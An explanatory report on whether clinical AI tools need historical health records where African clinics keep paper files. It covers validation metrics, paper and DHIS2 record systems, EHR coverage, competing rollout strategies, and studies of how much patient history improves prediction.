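# Do clinical AI tools need historical health records? Evidence and alternatives where records are kept on paper

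## What health records contribute to a clinical AI tool, and what paper changes

Clinical AI tools are programs that help health workers judge a patient's condition. Some estimate the risk that a patient will die or return to hospital, while others interpret X-rays or comment on a clinician's notes. Developers often build and test the risk-estimating tools on electronic health records (EHRs, also called electronic medical records or EMRs), which store each patient's clinical record as data that staff can search and analyse. A hospital that has used an EHR for ten years has an archive of many thousands of past patients' records, including what happened to them. Many clinics and public hospitals in sub-Saharan Africa have no such archive because their staff write on paper. Whether they can still use a clinical AI tool depends on what it needs from health records, which varies considerably between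 tools.

A two-year-old girl with a fever and fast breathing arrives at a district hospital that keeps paper files. The ward has one doctor and a long queue, so the nurse needs to know how likely the girl is to die in the next few days. A tool could estimate this from her age, temperature, breathing rate, blood oxygen and whether she can drink. The nurse can collect all of this in a few minutes, without old records, using a thermometer, a watch, a fingertip sensor and a question to the mother. The tool might do somewhat better if it also had the girl's history, such as whether she was born early or had pneumonia last year. An EHR might contain that history, but at this hospital the mother may remember it, or a clinician may have written it in the booklet she carries.

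### Training, running and validating a tool

A model learns the link between low oxygen and death from training data, which are past cases where someone recorded other children's signs and what happened to them. The recorded result, in this example whether the child died, is the outcome label. The finished model then needs run-time input, which is the information about the girl herself. Before the hospital relies on the tool, somebody should test it on validation data, which are cases with known outcomes that were not used in training, preferably from this hospital or one like it.

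A hospital can meet some of these needs without meeting them all, though people often group them together under the phrase "AI needs data". The girl's hospital could use a score that developers trained on half a million admissions on another continent, even if the hospital had no past records of her.

| Tool | Training data | Run-time input | Validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission predictor | Past admissions, linked to whether each patient came back | The patient's earlier admissions, diagnoses and medicines | Discharged patients, with later returns to hospital |
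| Triage score | Past arrivals, with their signs and outcomes | Age and signs on arrival | New arrivals, followed to discharge or death |
| Chest X-ray reader | Many X-rays, each with a diagnosis | One X-ray | Local X-rays with a diagnosis from experts or a better test |
| Language-model assistant | Very large amounts of general text | The clinician's notes or question | Local cases that clinicians judge, or patients' outcomes |

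Of these four, only the readmission predictor depends heavily on the patient's own medical history. All four need validation data, no matter how little data they need at run time.

Programs that read images can work without a patient's record. Amu and Oppong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Chronic Disease Prevention and Management in Sub-Saharan Africa*, describe one that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and reached clinically acceptable accuracy in an under-resourced Zambian population. A randomised trial in Tanzania is testing whether more patients go to follow-up care when such a program gives an immediate referral decision than when they wait the usual two to four weeks for a human grader. Amu and Oppong are more cautious about programs that predict which patients with chronic disease will develop complications or drop out of treatment. They expect that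 before using these, health systems will need something like the platform in South Africa's Western Cape, which links each patient's outpatient, pharmacy and laboratory data. This is consistent with the table, since these predictions resemble the readmission predictor much more than the X-ray reader.

### How to measure whether a tool is right

Suppose the hospital tries its tool on 100 children, of whom 10 later die. The tool flags 8 of those 10 as high-risk, so its sensitivity is 80%. It leaves 72 of the 90 survivors unflagged, so its specificity is also 80%. Even with these figures, 18 of the 26 children it flags survive, which is a real burden on a ward with one doctor.

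Sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off that separates high risk from low, but the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if two children died, with predicted risks of 0.9 and 0.4, and three survived, with predicted risks of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six ways to pair a child who died with one who survived. The model ranks five of these pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

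Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and how often the outcome occurs. If 100 children each have a predicted risk of 10% and about 10 die, the model is well calibrated for them. If 20 die, the predictions are half what they should be. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, halving every risk in the example of the five children leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a hospital that used the halved risks to give closer monitoring to every child above 20% would miss some who needed it.

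These measures apply to any yes-or-no judgement, so interpreting a high score requires knowing which judgement it refers to. Tuti, Okech and colleagues (2026), in *Using a novel hybrid AI-based paper-to-digital pipeline*, report an AUROC above 0.99 for software that reads ticked boxes on scanned newborn forms in Kenya. That score measures how well the software reads forms, not how well a model could predict which newborns will die.

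Calculating any of these numbers requires knowing each patient's outcome. Hospitals that keep paper records usually write the outcome down, but retrieving it later is harder.

### Where the information goes in a paper system

On admission, the girl gets a file. In a Kenyan newborn unit, which is better documented than most wards, the file can include an admission record, a monitoring chart, treatment sheets and a discharge summary or death notification. These records are close to what the developer of a risk model would want, but the only copy is handwritten and kept on a shelf. Staff also enter each patient on one line of a large book called a register, and different services keep different registers.

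In some countries the patient carries a record too. Malawi introduced booklets called health passports nationwide in the early 2000s, and its 2015 policy requires patients to bring them to every visit and clinicians to update them. For many rural outpatients the booklet is the main individual record, since facilities often lack the means to keep files on them. Taylor and Kazembe (2025), in *Revisiting the use and effectiveness of patient-held records in rural Malawi*, examined 61 completed pages and held a long group discussion with ten health workers from nine clinics in Zomba District. They report that after the consultation a data clerk copies the booklet entry into a register, and officers add up the registers every month.

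The booklets were a weak source of patient history. The pages for past illnesses, operations, allergies and family history were blank for most patients. Clinicians used about 50 different abbreviations, not always consistently, and had no national guideline on how to write an entry. They did not routinely read earlier entries, and some told patients to "bring it already opened to the right empty page." Some patients lost their booklets or had several. Those on HIV treatment had a separate confidential booklet, which they showed only to HIV staff. Some people let relatives use their booklets, so a tool relying on one could be given another person's history. The study covered only ten health workers and a small set of pages from one district, so it shows that these problems occur but not how common they are across Malawi.

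Paper is not always the worse source. In the earlier Malawian research that Taylor and Kazembe review, clinicians in a 2017 study preferred the booklets to electronic records for reliability and completeness, and a 2024 study found registers and booklets more complete than the national digital totals.

Those totals are stored in DHIS2 (District Health Information Software 2), a reporting platform from the University of Oslo. More than 70 countries use it, according to Clegg's *What Had to Exist Before AI Could Matter in African Healthcare*. In Kenya, according to Tuti and colleagues, records officers and health workers go through the paper files and registers by hand, code and count the cases, and type the totals into DHIS2. *Barriers and facilitators of the effective use of DHIS2 data* reports that smaller facilities in Uganda have no computer and must take paper reports to the district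 office, and that some run out of registers.

Monthly totals leave out the details of each patient. Suppose that DHIS2 shows 40 children with pneumonia and 3 deaths at a hospital this month. A health ministry can use those totals to plan oxygen supplies, but a developer cannot use them to train a risk model or calculate a tool's sensitivity or AUROC, because nothing connects the 3 deaths to the breathing rates and oxygen levels of the children who died. DHIS2 can also store individual records, but staff enter totals because national reports call for totals and staff don't have time to enter more.

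The totals are also incomplete. Shabani, Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Counting missing babies in Tanzania*, found that DHIS2 recorded about 8,500 newborn deaths a year between 2015 and 2024, compared with the 48,000 expected from a national household survey. Deaths outside health facilities explain some of the difference, but when the researchers adjusted the 2024 figures for home births, they still got only 5.9 deaths per 1,000 live births, compared with 24 in the survey. The 35 referral hospitals they studied had an entry for newborn deaths in 58.3% of months. That percentage is uncertain because Tanzania's system replaces zeros with blank cells to reduce server load, so a month without deaths looks the same as a month without a report.

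### How many facilities have electronic records

In a 2023 survey of Tanzanian health facilities, cited in Ifakara Health Institute's *Mid-Term Review (MTR) of the Health Sector Strategic Plan V (HSSP V)* (2025), 34% had a computer with internet access. About 23% used the government's main electronic record system. The share was 44.9% among health centres, 32.1% among district hospitals and 10.6% among dispensaries, the small clinics that make up most of the country's facilities. These percentages leave out other systems, including the one that all 28 regional hospitals use. The review also counts more than 3,000 primary care facilities with electronic records, or roughly three in ten. That agrees with a 2023 Ministry of Health profile, cited in Daily News' *How strengthening health data can help Tanzania save more lives*, which found that over 70% of primary care facilities still relied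 on paper. Links between facilities are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, The Citizen's *Government connects 222 public health facilities to digital records system* reported that 222 facilities had been connected to a platform for exchanging patient information, in a country that had 11,211 registered facilities in 2024.

Clegg reports that fewer than 18% of hospitals in Nigeria have electronic records. The article, a profile of an engineer who built such systems at the records company Helium Health, gives no source for the figure, so it is best treated as rough. Clegg also reports that these hospitals cluster in cities and in the private sector. This seems more important than the exact figure, because it means the patients in any Nigerian dataset are likely to be those least typical of the country. Malawi's electronic records are also mostly in urban, private or larger government facilities.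 Tuti and colleagues report that Kenya has not adopted electronic records at scale, and that inpatient care is the hardest part of a hospital to digitise because it involves many steps over many days.

Rwanda is much further along. Clegg says it has a national EHR in all public facilities, though Benamara (2026), in *Health Data Without Continuity*, refers only to "a large proportion of facilities". Benamara also quotes Jean-Philbert Nsengimana, chief digital adviser at the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention, as saying that more than half of the continent's health facilities have no connection to power or the internet.

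A hospital with an EHR may still lack a patient's full history. Nigerian hospitals can register patients without a national identity number, so one person may have several unconnected records. A hospital that changes its software supplier may also not transfer the old records. A readmission predictor would perform poorly in such a hospital, even if every ward had a computer.

### What happens when a paper clinic goes digital

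*Health Care Providers’ Experiences and Perspectives* (Olomi, Manongi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot of electronic records for pregnancy, birth and newborn care in six facilities in Tanzania's Kilimanjaro region, from small dispensaries to a regional referral hospital. The system ran on tablets from October 2022 to August 2024 and could work offline. The researchers interviewed 6 health managers and held group discussions with 29 health workers.

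Staff liked the electronic system. They could look up whether a woman with eclampsia (seizures in pregnancy) had already received magnesium, and the system alerted them to high blood pressure or low haemoglobin, whereas the paper register only records the value. But electricity and internet connections failed, and some staff had little experience with computers. Tablets were also in short supply. One participant described a workplace with six tablets for six workers, and warned that colleagues' work might be disrupted on a day when only three tablets worked. This participant thought more tablets would make staff less reliant on paper. The system also lacked a field for the BCG (tuberculosis) vaccine and did not exchange data with the hospital's management software. One health worker argued that the system was cheaper than paper, at about 5,000 shillings a month for internet against 40,000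 for a printed register, but this leaves out the tablets, training and repairs. The study is stronger evidence about the obstacles than about the benefits, because it did not measure whether patients fared better and all its participants had trained on the system and taken part in the pilot.

National rules required the six facilities to keep their paper registers throughout, so staff recorded the same patients twice. Double recording is common elsewhere too, often because staff don't trust the power supply. *Barriers to the implementation of electronic medical records in Northwest Ethiopia* reports that outages in the city of Bahir Dar can last up to 12 hours, and that some facilities have a set procedure for typing in the paper notes afterwards. In *Investigating Strategies for Sustaining Modern Health Information Systems for Enhanced Care Delivery*, health workers in Haiti said they wanted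 to escape paper but did not believe they could. *Health Care Workers’ Perspectives on the Barriers and Facilitators* found that many staff in South Africa kept a paper backup for fear of losing data, even though generators cover part of the power cuts there.

A count of EHRs does not show the problems that a partly digital hospital creates for a clinical AI tool. If staff do not later type in the paper notes they took during a power cut, the archive will lack the patients seen in those hours. Those patients may differ from the rest, because a night-time emergency is easier to leave on paper than a routine morning visit. A tool that takes its run-time input from the EHR also stops working whenever the EHR does, whereas a nurse with a thermometer and a watch could still use a printed triage score.

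## Three views on whether electronic records must come first

A health ministry whose hospitals keep most records on paper has to decide what to do about clinical AI until those records are electronic. Some people would build electronic records first, because they think AI tools depend on them. Others would start now with tools that don't need local historical records. A third group would collect a small amount of new data for each clinical problem, without waiting for a full record system. All three groups want electronic records eventually, but they disagree about the order of the work and how many useful tools have to wait.

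### Build the records first

The South African Medical Association, which represents the country's doctors, has proposed a single EHR for all South Africans, in public and private care. It regards this as the necessary first step towards AI in medicine, mainly because AI needs training data with clear outcome labels, such as whether a patient developed a disease. South Africa struggles to produce such data because its provinces use different systems, of which there were 42 in 2018.

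Suppose a man with diabetes attends a clinic in the Eastern Cape and has a stroke three years later in Johannesburg. Only the clinic's computer holds his earlier blood pressure and blood sugar readings, and only the hospital's computer holds the stroke. A developer using just the clinic's records would label him as never having had a stroke, and a model trained on them would learn from that error. Linking the two records would correct the label and help the doctor who treats him in Johannesburg.

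*Integration of AI in healthcare requires an interoperable digital data ecosystem* (Mandl, Gottlieb and Mandel, 2024) claims more generally that electronic health information "is needed to develop AI tools for health", and that data will flow between systems only if those systems follow common standards. The first claim is about developing tools, and a clinic that keeps its notes on paper could still use a tool that someone else developed from electronic data. Electronic health information is also a wider category than EHRs, and would presumably include a collection of digital X-rays. So the paper supports the view that somebody must have electronic data, but not that every hospital must.

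The "records first" view also depends on the belief that the data should be local, which many African officials hold. Apiko and Musoni (2025) report in *Realising the potential of AI for diagnostics in Africa* that policymakers on the continent believe foreign tools, which are trained mostly on Western data, "often fail when applied to African populations". Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that models "need to be trained on our own data" (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). The concern is partly medical, because a model trained on data from hospitals where malaria is rare has had little chance to learn what a fever means where malaria is common.

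Apiko and Musoni want more money for digital health records, data centres, cybersecurity and staff training, but they do not say that records must come first. They mostly examine uses of AI in medical imaging, where a tool needs the least information from a patient's record. Their paper therefore supports the case for local data better than the case for waiting until every clinic has an EHR.

Two further arguments for introducing electronic records first have little to do with training. First, a hospital that adopts a tool needs to know if it later gets worse, for example because a new treatment has cut deaths and the predicted risks are now too high. Staff could compare predictions with outcomes every month using an EHR, but with paper records somebody has to find the files by hand. Second, electronic records are useful even if AI turns out not to be. The South African Medical Association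 expects them to reduce repeated tests and help the government plan services. If those benefits justify the cost, a ministry has reason to build the system regardless of AI.

Supporters of this view often point to Rwanda. In April 2025 it opened a National Health Intelligence Centre, whose models forecast disease outbreaks up to three months ahead, so the health ministry can spray for malaria only where the risk is high. Clegg quotes Tosin Felixson-Yusuf, the Helium Health engineer, who credits this to "years of deliberate data infrastructure building" rather than better technology. The example is weaker evidence that clinical tools need electronic records first, because an outbreak model mainly needs to know how many cases occurred in each place and when. In principle, clinics could supply those counts without an electronic record for each patient, if they reported promptly and completely.

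### The danger of a half-built archive

Felixson-Yusuf also gives a strong reason to be careful with existing electronic records. Nigeria's come mostly from private and city hospitals, so any model built on them "inherits that skew structurally", in the words of Clegg's article.

A made-up example shows how this could hurt patients. At a private hospital in Lagos, children with pneumonia and low blood oxygen get oxygen within minutes, and 5 in 100 die. At a rural clinic without oxygen, 20 in 100 die. A model trained only on the Lagos children would estimate a similar child's risk of death at the rural clinic at about 5%, a quarter of the true figure. More records from Lagos would make the estimate more precise for Lagos but leave it just as wrong for the clinic.

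The Nigerian records are also spread across dozens of separate platforms without shared standards. To follow patients over time, Felixson-Yusuf's team had to build a model that estimates from indirect signs whether two records belong to the same person. The team removes names and contact details before analysis to protect privacy, which makes matching harder. Felixson-Yusuf says the model works well enough to begin building patient histories, but "not perfectly". Most platforms also have no way to turn a child's record into an adult's, so an adult patient's record may still wrongly refer to a guardian.

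Better-resourced countries have similar problems. In *Challenges and Opportunities for Data Sharing Related to Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Kaushik, Barcellona and colleagues reviewed 22 studies, 12 of them from Africa, on data sharing in low- and middle-income countries. The main obstacles included unreliable internet, missing equipment and poor motivation among staff and managers. The researchers then interviewed 15 people in Thailand (experts, developers, officials and health workers), who described inconsistent data systems, unclear policies and too little staff time. The review covers studies only up to October 2022, and 15 people are too few to represent a country, but the interviews suggest that a health system can install electronic records and still not have data that a developer can use.

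People who want records first can reply that these are reasons to build a complete national system instead of a patchy one. That design seems right to me, but it makes the wait longer.

### Start now with tools that need no local archive

Bill Gates, who chairs the Gates Foundation, one of the world's largest funders of global health, argues that waiting also does harm. *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (allAfrica, 2026) reports a July 2026 speech in Rwanda in which Gates said that AI left to the market would benefit "a very narrow part of the world" and that this "would be a great injustice". He argues that Africa should get the tools early because its health workers are the most overloaded.

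In *Expanding access to health care through AI*, Gates (2026) puts sub-Saharan Africa's shortage at nearly 6 million health workers, more than any hiring programme could supply soon. Gates also cites a World Health Organization estimate that low-quality care contributes to 6 to 8 million deaths a year in low- and middle-income countries. The estimate does not measure how many of those deaths a clinical AI tool could prevent, and waiting for electronic records leads to avoidable deaths only if the tools work.

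Gates writes that Rwanda has one health worker per 1,000 people, against a recommended four, and would need 180 years to close the gap at the current pace. The 180-year figure looks doubtful because Cullinan reported in the same month that Rwanda had almost achieved its goal of quadrupling its health workforce in four years, though the two may count different workers. If Rwanda is training more staff successfully, the case for speed is weaker, though new staff could use the tools too.

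The main programme behind this view is Horizon 1000, which the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced in January 2026. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 primary care clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That comes to about $50,000 per clinic. The programme starts in Rwanda and will later expand to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

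In OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026), the company describes tools that help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on administration. It does not mention patient records. ITWeb Africa's *Gates, OpenAI unite for $50m AI health initiative in Africa* adds triage, record-keeping and communication in several languages. These tools make different demands on a clinic:

- A nurse could ask a guideline assistant how to treat a child with fast breathing, and type in the child's signs. The clinic would need a device, power and probably a connection, but no EHR.
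- A record-keeping tool produces digital notes. If the clinic stores them under the right patient's name, the programme would start to build the very archive that others want to build first.
- Gates also hopes that a patient's own AI adviser will summarise the problem for the clinic, so that the patient need not describe it again. The clinic would need some digital way to receive the summary.

Rwanda is an easy place to start. Ingabire says internet access reaches about 97% of the population, and Capital FM's *Rwanda Pioneers Africa’s First AI Partnership with OpenAI and Gates Foundation* reports that the country's "strong record in digital health innovation" was one reason for choosing it. Good results there would not show that the same tools work in a clinic with paper files and frequent power cuts. Nigeria, where few hospitals have electronic records, would be a more informative test.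 TechTrends KE's *The Gates Foundation Brings OpenAI Into African Health Systems* similarly criticizes the plan for assuming stable electricity, constant internet access and local technical skill.

Gates does not dismiss any of this, and in the July speech he called digital systems "the foundation" for the next generation of health care, which AI will power. The Gates Foundation's spending plans are similarly mixed. In September 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion over two years for AI, of which about 40%, or $400 million, will go to health care. It will spend another 10% on the "digital foundation" of AI across all its fields, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). The one example given is datasets in languages that AI tools do not yet handle, which would help a chatbot in a rural clinic but would not provide patients'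 medical histories. Alongside the pledge, the foundation accepts that effective tools need data from the places where they are used.

The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, offers a better example of acting without historical records. Its head, Peter Sands, says it has spent $170 million over four years on tuberculosis screening with AI. Working with Chad's government, it sent mobile clinics into camps for Sudanese refugees. The camps had no radiologists, so Sands saw "no alternative" to software for interpreting the screening. Refugees are unlikely to have usable medical records at a new clinic, but the software works without them. Sands still warns that many African primary care facilities lack internet access and some lack power.

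What works for X-rays may not work for the rest of medicine. In the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers 2026 Report* (2026), Gates describes Gaudence Ngendahayo, a Rwandan community health worker whose phone could one day help her recognise danger signs, decide when to refer a patient and predict which medicines will run out. She can observe the danger signs herself, but predicting medicine shortages requires records of past stock levels and patient numbers.

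### Collect the data that a decision needs

The third approach starts from a clinical decision and works back to the data needed for it. At the district hospital with the feverish two-year-old, the decision is which children to watch most closely. Staff could record each child's signs on one page and later add whether the child survived. That page would leave out most of what an EHR contains, but it would have the signs and the outcome together.

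Kenya shows why this appeals to people who want EHRs. Its hospitals have not adopted them at scale, so Tuti and colleagues' software takes data from the newborn forms that nurses already fill in, and the ward can keep using paper.

VillageReach, a non-profit that works on health care delivery in Africa, applies a similar test to digital systems in general. Its *Building the Foundations for Paperless Health Systems in Africa* (2026), by Funke Ogwa and Ronald Ng'eno, argues that going paperless helps "only when the information collected leads to a useful response". It advises countries to begin with the decisions they want to improve and what staff would need in order to act. A report that medicines are running low, for instance, is useful only if it reaches a team that can authorise and deliver more.

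The same test applies to a risk score. If a tool flags a child as high-risk but the ward has no oxygen and no one to watch her, the flag doesn't change her care, however accurate it is. Ogwa and Ng'eno write about paperless health systems, not AI, and they want those systems built. They argue against collecting information without a use for it, which is narrower than arguing for keeping paper.

Sands makes a similar complaint about AI. He wants people to frame it "around problems needing solutions" instead of looking for uses for tools they already have. A developer who begins with an archive can easily make this mistake. Many EHRs contain plenty of billing codes and laboratory results, so the developer may model whatever those data happen to predict, which may not be what a nurse in a busy clinic needs to know.

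One serious objection to collecting data problem by problem is that the new page may only help answer the question its designers had in mind. If researchers later want to know whether children born early do worse, and the page did not record prematurity, they have to start collecting data again. An EHR archive might already contain the information they need.

The other objection is that separate projects create separate forms. Ogwa and Ng'eno themselves describe a nurse who enters the same patient's details in several registers. They also cite Eric Remera's account of how Rwanda had separate systems for different health programmes, found that these duplicated work, and moved towards an integrated one. Ten AI projects, each with a one-page form, could create the same duplication for the nurse. A ministry that takes this approach would probably need to agree on shared forms and patient numbers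 early, which is already part of building an EHR.

### Costs and timescales

A ministry could choose more easily if it knew what a national EHR costs, but VillageReach gives no total because the cost depends on which services a country connects and what its facilities already have. It separates the initial costs (devices, training and connecting systems) from annual costs such as internet access, repairs, software upgrades, security and technical support. Donors may prefer to fund the initial costs because they end. If a hospital's tablets break after the grant runs out, it will go back to paper and stop adding to its electronic archive.

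The $50,000 per clinic in Horizon 1000 is not a fair comparison because it includes the value of technology and technical support, and it pays for AI tools on top of whatever power, connections and records a clinic already has. Mark Suzman, the Gates Foundation's chief executive, said that greater efficiency from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health (Bishop, 2026, *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health*).

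There is more evidence on how long digitisation takes. Ingabire says Rwanda began its digital work more than 15 years ago and still has "a lot of data that we're not using". South Africa's 2018 health summit identified an urgent need for a universal EHR, and the national strategy for 2019 to 2024 made a complete EHR a priority. By 2025 the South African Medical Association saw limited progress in connecting the provinces and the private sector. Kenya passed its Digital Health Act in 2023, and Nigeria launched a programme to connect its systems in March 2024. Rwanda is a small country with a determined government, so a larger country may need more than 15 years.

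A new electronic health record (EHR) system starts with no historical data. If a hospital installs one in January 2027, a developer who wants to predict which patients with diabetes will have kidney failure within five years must wait until 2032 for the first patients to complete five years of follow-up. A model that predicts deaths during a hospital stay could have useful data much sooner. Each year of delay in installing the system also delays the long-term models by a year, which is a fair argument for putting records first, but those models won't help patients who need care now.

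VillageReach suggests a middle course, in which each country decides which gaps it must close before going paperless and which it can close along the way. Applied to AI, that means sorting tools by what they need, and the sorting depends on six factual questions:

1. How much accuracy does a patient's past add to what a nurse can measure or ask on the day? The more it adds, the stronger the case for building records first.
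2. Does a model that learned from another hospital's records still work on local patients, perhaps after some adjustment? Anyone who wants to start now with a borrowed risk score is relying on this.
3. Can a hospital turn its paper records into data that are accurate enough to use, at a cost it can afford?
4. Can a new dataset, collected for one purpose, do the job of an archive, and how many patients would it need?
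5. Can staff run a tool at the bedside while they keep their notes on paper, without so much extra typing that they give it up?
6. Can a hospital find out whether a tool is right, and whether it stays right, without an electronic archive?

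## How much accuracy a patient's past adds

The nurse treating the feverish two-year-old can measure the girl's oxygen level but may not know that she had pneumonia last year. To estimate how much accuracy such history adds, researchers build two versions of a model, one using only what staff can learn on the day and one also using the patient's past. They must train both versions with the same method and test them on the same patients. Otherwise, a higher AUROC could come from a better algorithm or from patients whose outcomes are easier to predict.

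*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for triage patients* used data on 189,716 emergency patients to predict who would need intensive care. The models did better when demographic details, medical history and the main complaint were added to vital signs. Because the researchers added all three together, the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from history. Some of it may have come from the main complaint, which a nurse can ask about without any record.

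Researchers can also vary the lookback window, which is how much of a patient's past the model is given. This shows whether a hospital needs six months of records or twenty years.

### Two earlier studies

*Predicting hospital admission at emergency department triage using machine learning* (Hong, Haimovich and Taylor, 2018) tested triage information and patient history separately and together. The study used 560,486 adult visits to three American emergency departments to predict, on arrival, whether the hospital would admit the patient. The triage model used vital signs, the main complaint and the urgency level the nurse assigned. The history model used past diagnoses, current medicines, earlier visits and up to a year of old test results. Both also used demographic details such as age. With the same algorithm, AUROC was 0.874 from triage information, 0.871 from history and 0.924 from both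 together.

Of every 1,000 people who arrived, the hospitals admitted 297 and sent 703 home. Hong and colleagues set the cut-off for each version to give a specificity of 85%, so each one wrongly predicts admission for about 105 of the 703 people sent home.

| Information given to the model | AUROC | Admissions flagged, out of 297 |
|---|---|---|
| Triage only | 0.874 | About 205 |
| History only | 0.871 | About 217 |
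| Triage and history | 0.924 | About 247 |
| Short list of variables | 0.910 | About 235 |

History therefore helped the model correctly predict about 42 more admissions per 1,000 arrivals, without more false alarms. That would help a hospital that wants to prepare beds early, but it doesn't mean that 42 more people got the care they needed, since doctors admitted all 297 anyway.

Admission is also an unusual outcome because doctors decide it. The doctors could read the same records as the model, and a doctor may admit a patient with chest pain partly because of an earlier heart attack. Some of the accuracy that history adds in this study may therefore come from predicting how doctors respond to it. What doctors have read in the records has less effect on an outcome such as a child's death from pneumonia.

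The short list contained the urgency level, demographic details, recent hospital visits, the number of past operations and counts of medicines by type. It was enough to identify about 30 of the 42 extra admissions without old laboratory results or a list of past diagnoses. A nurse could ask patients for several of these items, but Hong and colleagues took them all from the record and did not test whether patients' answers would work as well.

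Hardin and Reps (2021), in *Evaluating the impact of covariate lookback times on performance*, varied the lookback window instead. They predicted four outcomes over the next year for people in five American databases who were starting medication for high blood pressure. They tried seven windows, from 14 days to everything on record, and repeated each combination of database, outcome and window with ten random splits of the data, producing 1,400 models.

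Within any one database, changing how far back the model looked in patients' records moved AUROC by less than 0.04. The largest change was for diabetes in a database of people aged 65 and over, where AUROC rose from 0.593 with 14 days of records to 0.631 with the whole record. For three other outcomes, the largest differences were 0.029 for bleeding in the stomach or gut, 0.015 for stroke and 0.012 for kidney disease. Most of the improvement came within the first year, so Hardin and Reps recommend a window of 365 days.

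Even the shortest window included the day of the first prescription, when a doctor had presumably just examined the patient. The model also still had the patient's age and sex. The study therefore shows that old records added little to recent ones, which is good news for a clinic that can find out a patient's recent history. It doesn't show how a model would do with no medical record at all.

Hardin and Reps also describe three earlier prediction studies that found much the same. In one, which used Korean insurance data on patients who had a procedure to open blocked heart arteries, three years of hospital records predicted deaths in hospital no better than one year did. Another, an Australian study of severe bleeding in pregnancy, found that looking further back in the records revealed more of the women's chronic diseases but did not improve the predictions.

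### Slow diseases

Old records should be most useful for predicting a disease that develops over decades. Bowel cancer usually begins as a harmless growth, and disease models estimate that the growth takes roughly 10 to 26 years to become cancer. Raviez, Wang and Delaney (2026), in *How Deep is the Signal?*, looked for early signs of bowel cancer in general practice records from north-west London. They compared 1,008 people who developed the disease with 9,582 who did not, all registered for at least 30 years, and gave the same model between 2 and 30 years of each person's records.

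The model's AUROC rose from 0.551 with 2 years of history to 0.583 with 10 years and 0.590 with 18. About 80% of that gain came from extending the history to 10 years. Going beyond 18 years did not help, and AUROC was 0.580 with all 30 years. Even with 18 years, when the model compared a patient who had the outcome with one who did not, it ranked them correctly only about 59% of the time.

These scores are low partly because of two design choices. First, the researchers matched each cancer patient with people of the same sex and nearly the same age. Bowel cancer is much more common in old age, so without matching, a model would get many pairs right just by ranking a 75-year-old above a 30-year-old. Second, the researchers hid records from the 12 months before diagnosis. Patients often see their doctor about symptoms in those months, so a model given records of those visits would partly be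 detecting a diagnosis already under way.

Both choices make sense for a study of early signs. But clinicians know a patient's age and can ask about current bleeding or weight loss, so a real tool would start from a much higher AUROC, and 18 years of records would probably add less than 0.04 to it.

The gain may also be too high because the researchers trained the model once, on full histories, and shortened the histories only for testing. A model trained specifically on two-year histories might have scored better than 0.551. On the other hand, the London records from the 1990s are thin, and better old records might have raised accuracy further. Staff entered about 5 million events a year then, compared with about 130 million in the 2020s. Raviez and colleagues doubt that thin records fully explain the plateau, because the windows between 18 and 24 years still added data without improving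 the predictions.

Other studies of long-term illness also find some value in a patient's history. *Sequence models reveal diagnosis accumulation pathways beyond comorbidity burden* (2026) used up to 13 years of Austrian hospital claims to predict new diseases in 131 groups over the following five years. The sequence of earlier diagnoses added information beyond the patient's overall burden of disease. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports gains that level off, both for patients who had a type of chemotherapy and for patients with multiple sclerosis.

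### When a recent measurement does most of the work

How much a patient's history adds also depends on whether the clinic has a current measurement of what it wants to predict. A nurse who has just measured a man's blood pressure needs last year's reading less when judging whether he will soon be diagnosed with hypertension.

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-specific value of longitudinal clinical information and model complexity for dynamic prediction*, studied 646 people with type 2 diabetes who had four yearly check-ups at a hospital in Shenzhen, China. They used models to predict five complications over the next year. One version of each model used only the current check-up, while the other also used the average of earlier measurements and the change since the previous visit. They tested both versions with two algorithms.

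| Outcome | Change in AUROC from adding history |
|---|---|
| Hypertension | +0.097 to +0.118 |
| Fatty liver disease | +0.022 to +0.025 |
| Coronary heart disease | -0.003 to +0.001 |
| Diabetic eye disease | -0.001 with both algorithms |
| Diabetic kidney disease | -0.010 to -0.001 |

The hypertension figure is the largest gain from history in any of these studies, but it comes from an analysis that left out some current measurements. In this main analysis, the researchers withheld the measurements most closely tied to each diagnosis, including current blood pressure for hypertension. No clinic would do that, since a blood pressure cuff is one of the few instruments it is likely to have. The researchers also ran four variations, one of which put such measurements back, and the gain in these was still between 0.075 and 0.115, so the missing reading doesn't explain all of it.

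Including predictions made at each patient's first check-up reduced the gain to 0.031, as expected, since a first visit has no earlier visits to draw on. A clinic that sees many people for the first time would therefore benefit much less from patient history than one whose patients return every year.

The outcome was also a recorded diagnosis, which can come after the disease starts. The group's average blood pressure at the first check-up was 147/92, above the common threshold of 140/90, so some patients probably had hypertension before anyone recorded it. For these patients, the useful step is for the nurse to act on the current reading.

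Current measurements had a far larger effect for kidney disease. When the researchers put back the measurements taken closest to the diagnosis, the AUROC of a model without history rose from 0.767 to 0.972. Some of that rise probably comes from detecting kidney disease that was present but not yet recorded. A clinic would still want to detect that disease, and could do so with a test done today.

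Palacios, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Reasoning in Pediatric Diabetes Outcome Prediction from Multimodal Medical Records*, tested this more directly at a children's hospital in Texas. They used a language model to predict seven outcomes two years after diagnosis in young people with type 2 diabetes, based on the first 18 months of records. They split each record in two. One part held the test results and diagnoses that define the outcome, such as earlier blood sugar results for blood sugar control. The other held everything else, including medicines, other tests and social circumstances.

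Predictions from the outcome's own earlier values had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for predictions from all the other data. Adding the other data to a complete set of earlier values changed AUROC by between -0.005 and +0.018, depending on the outcome.

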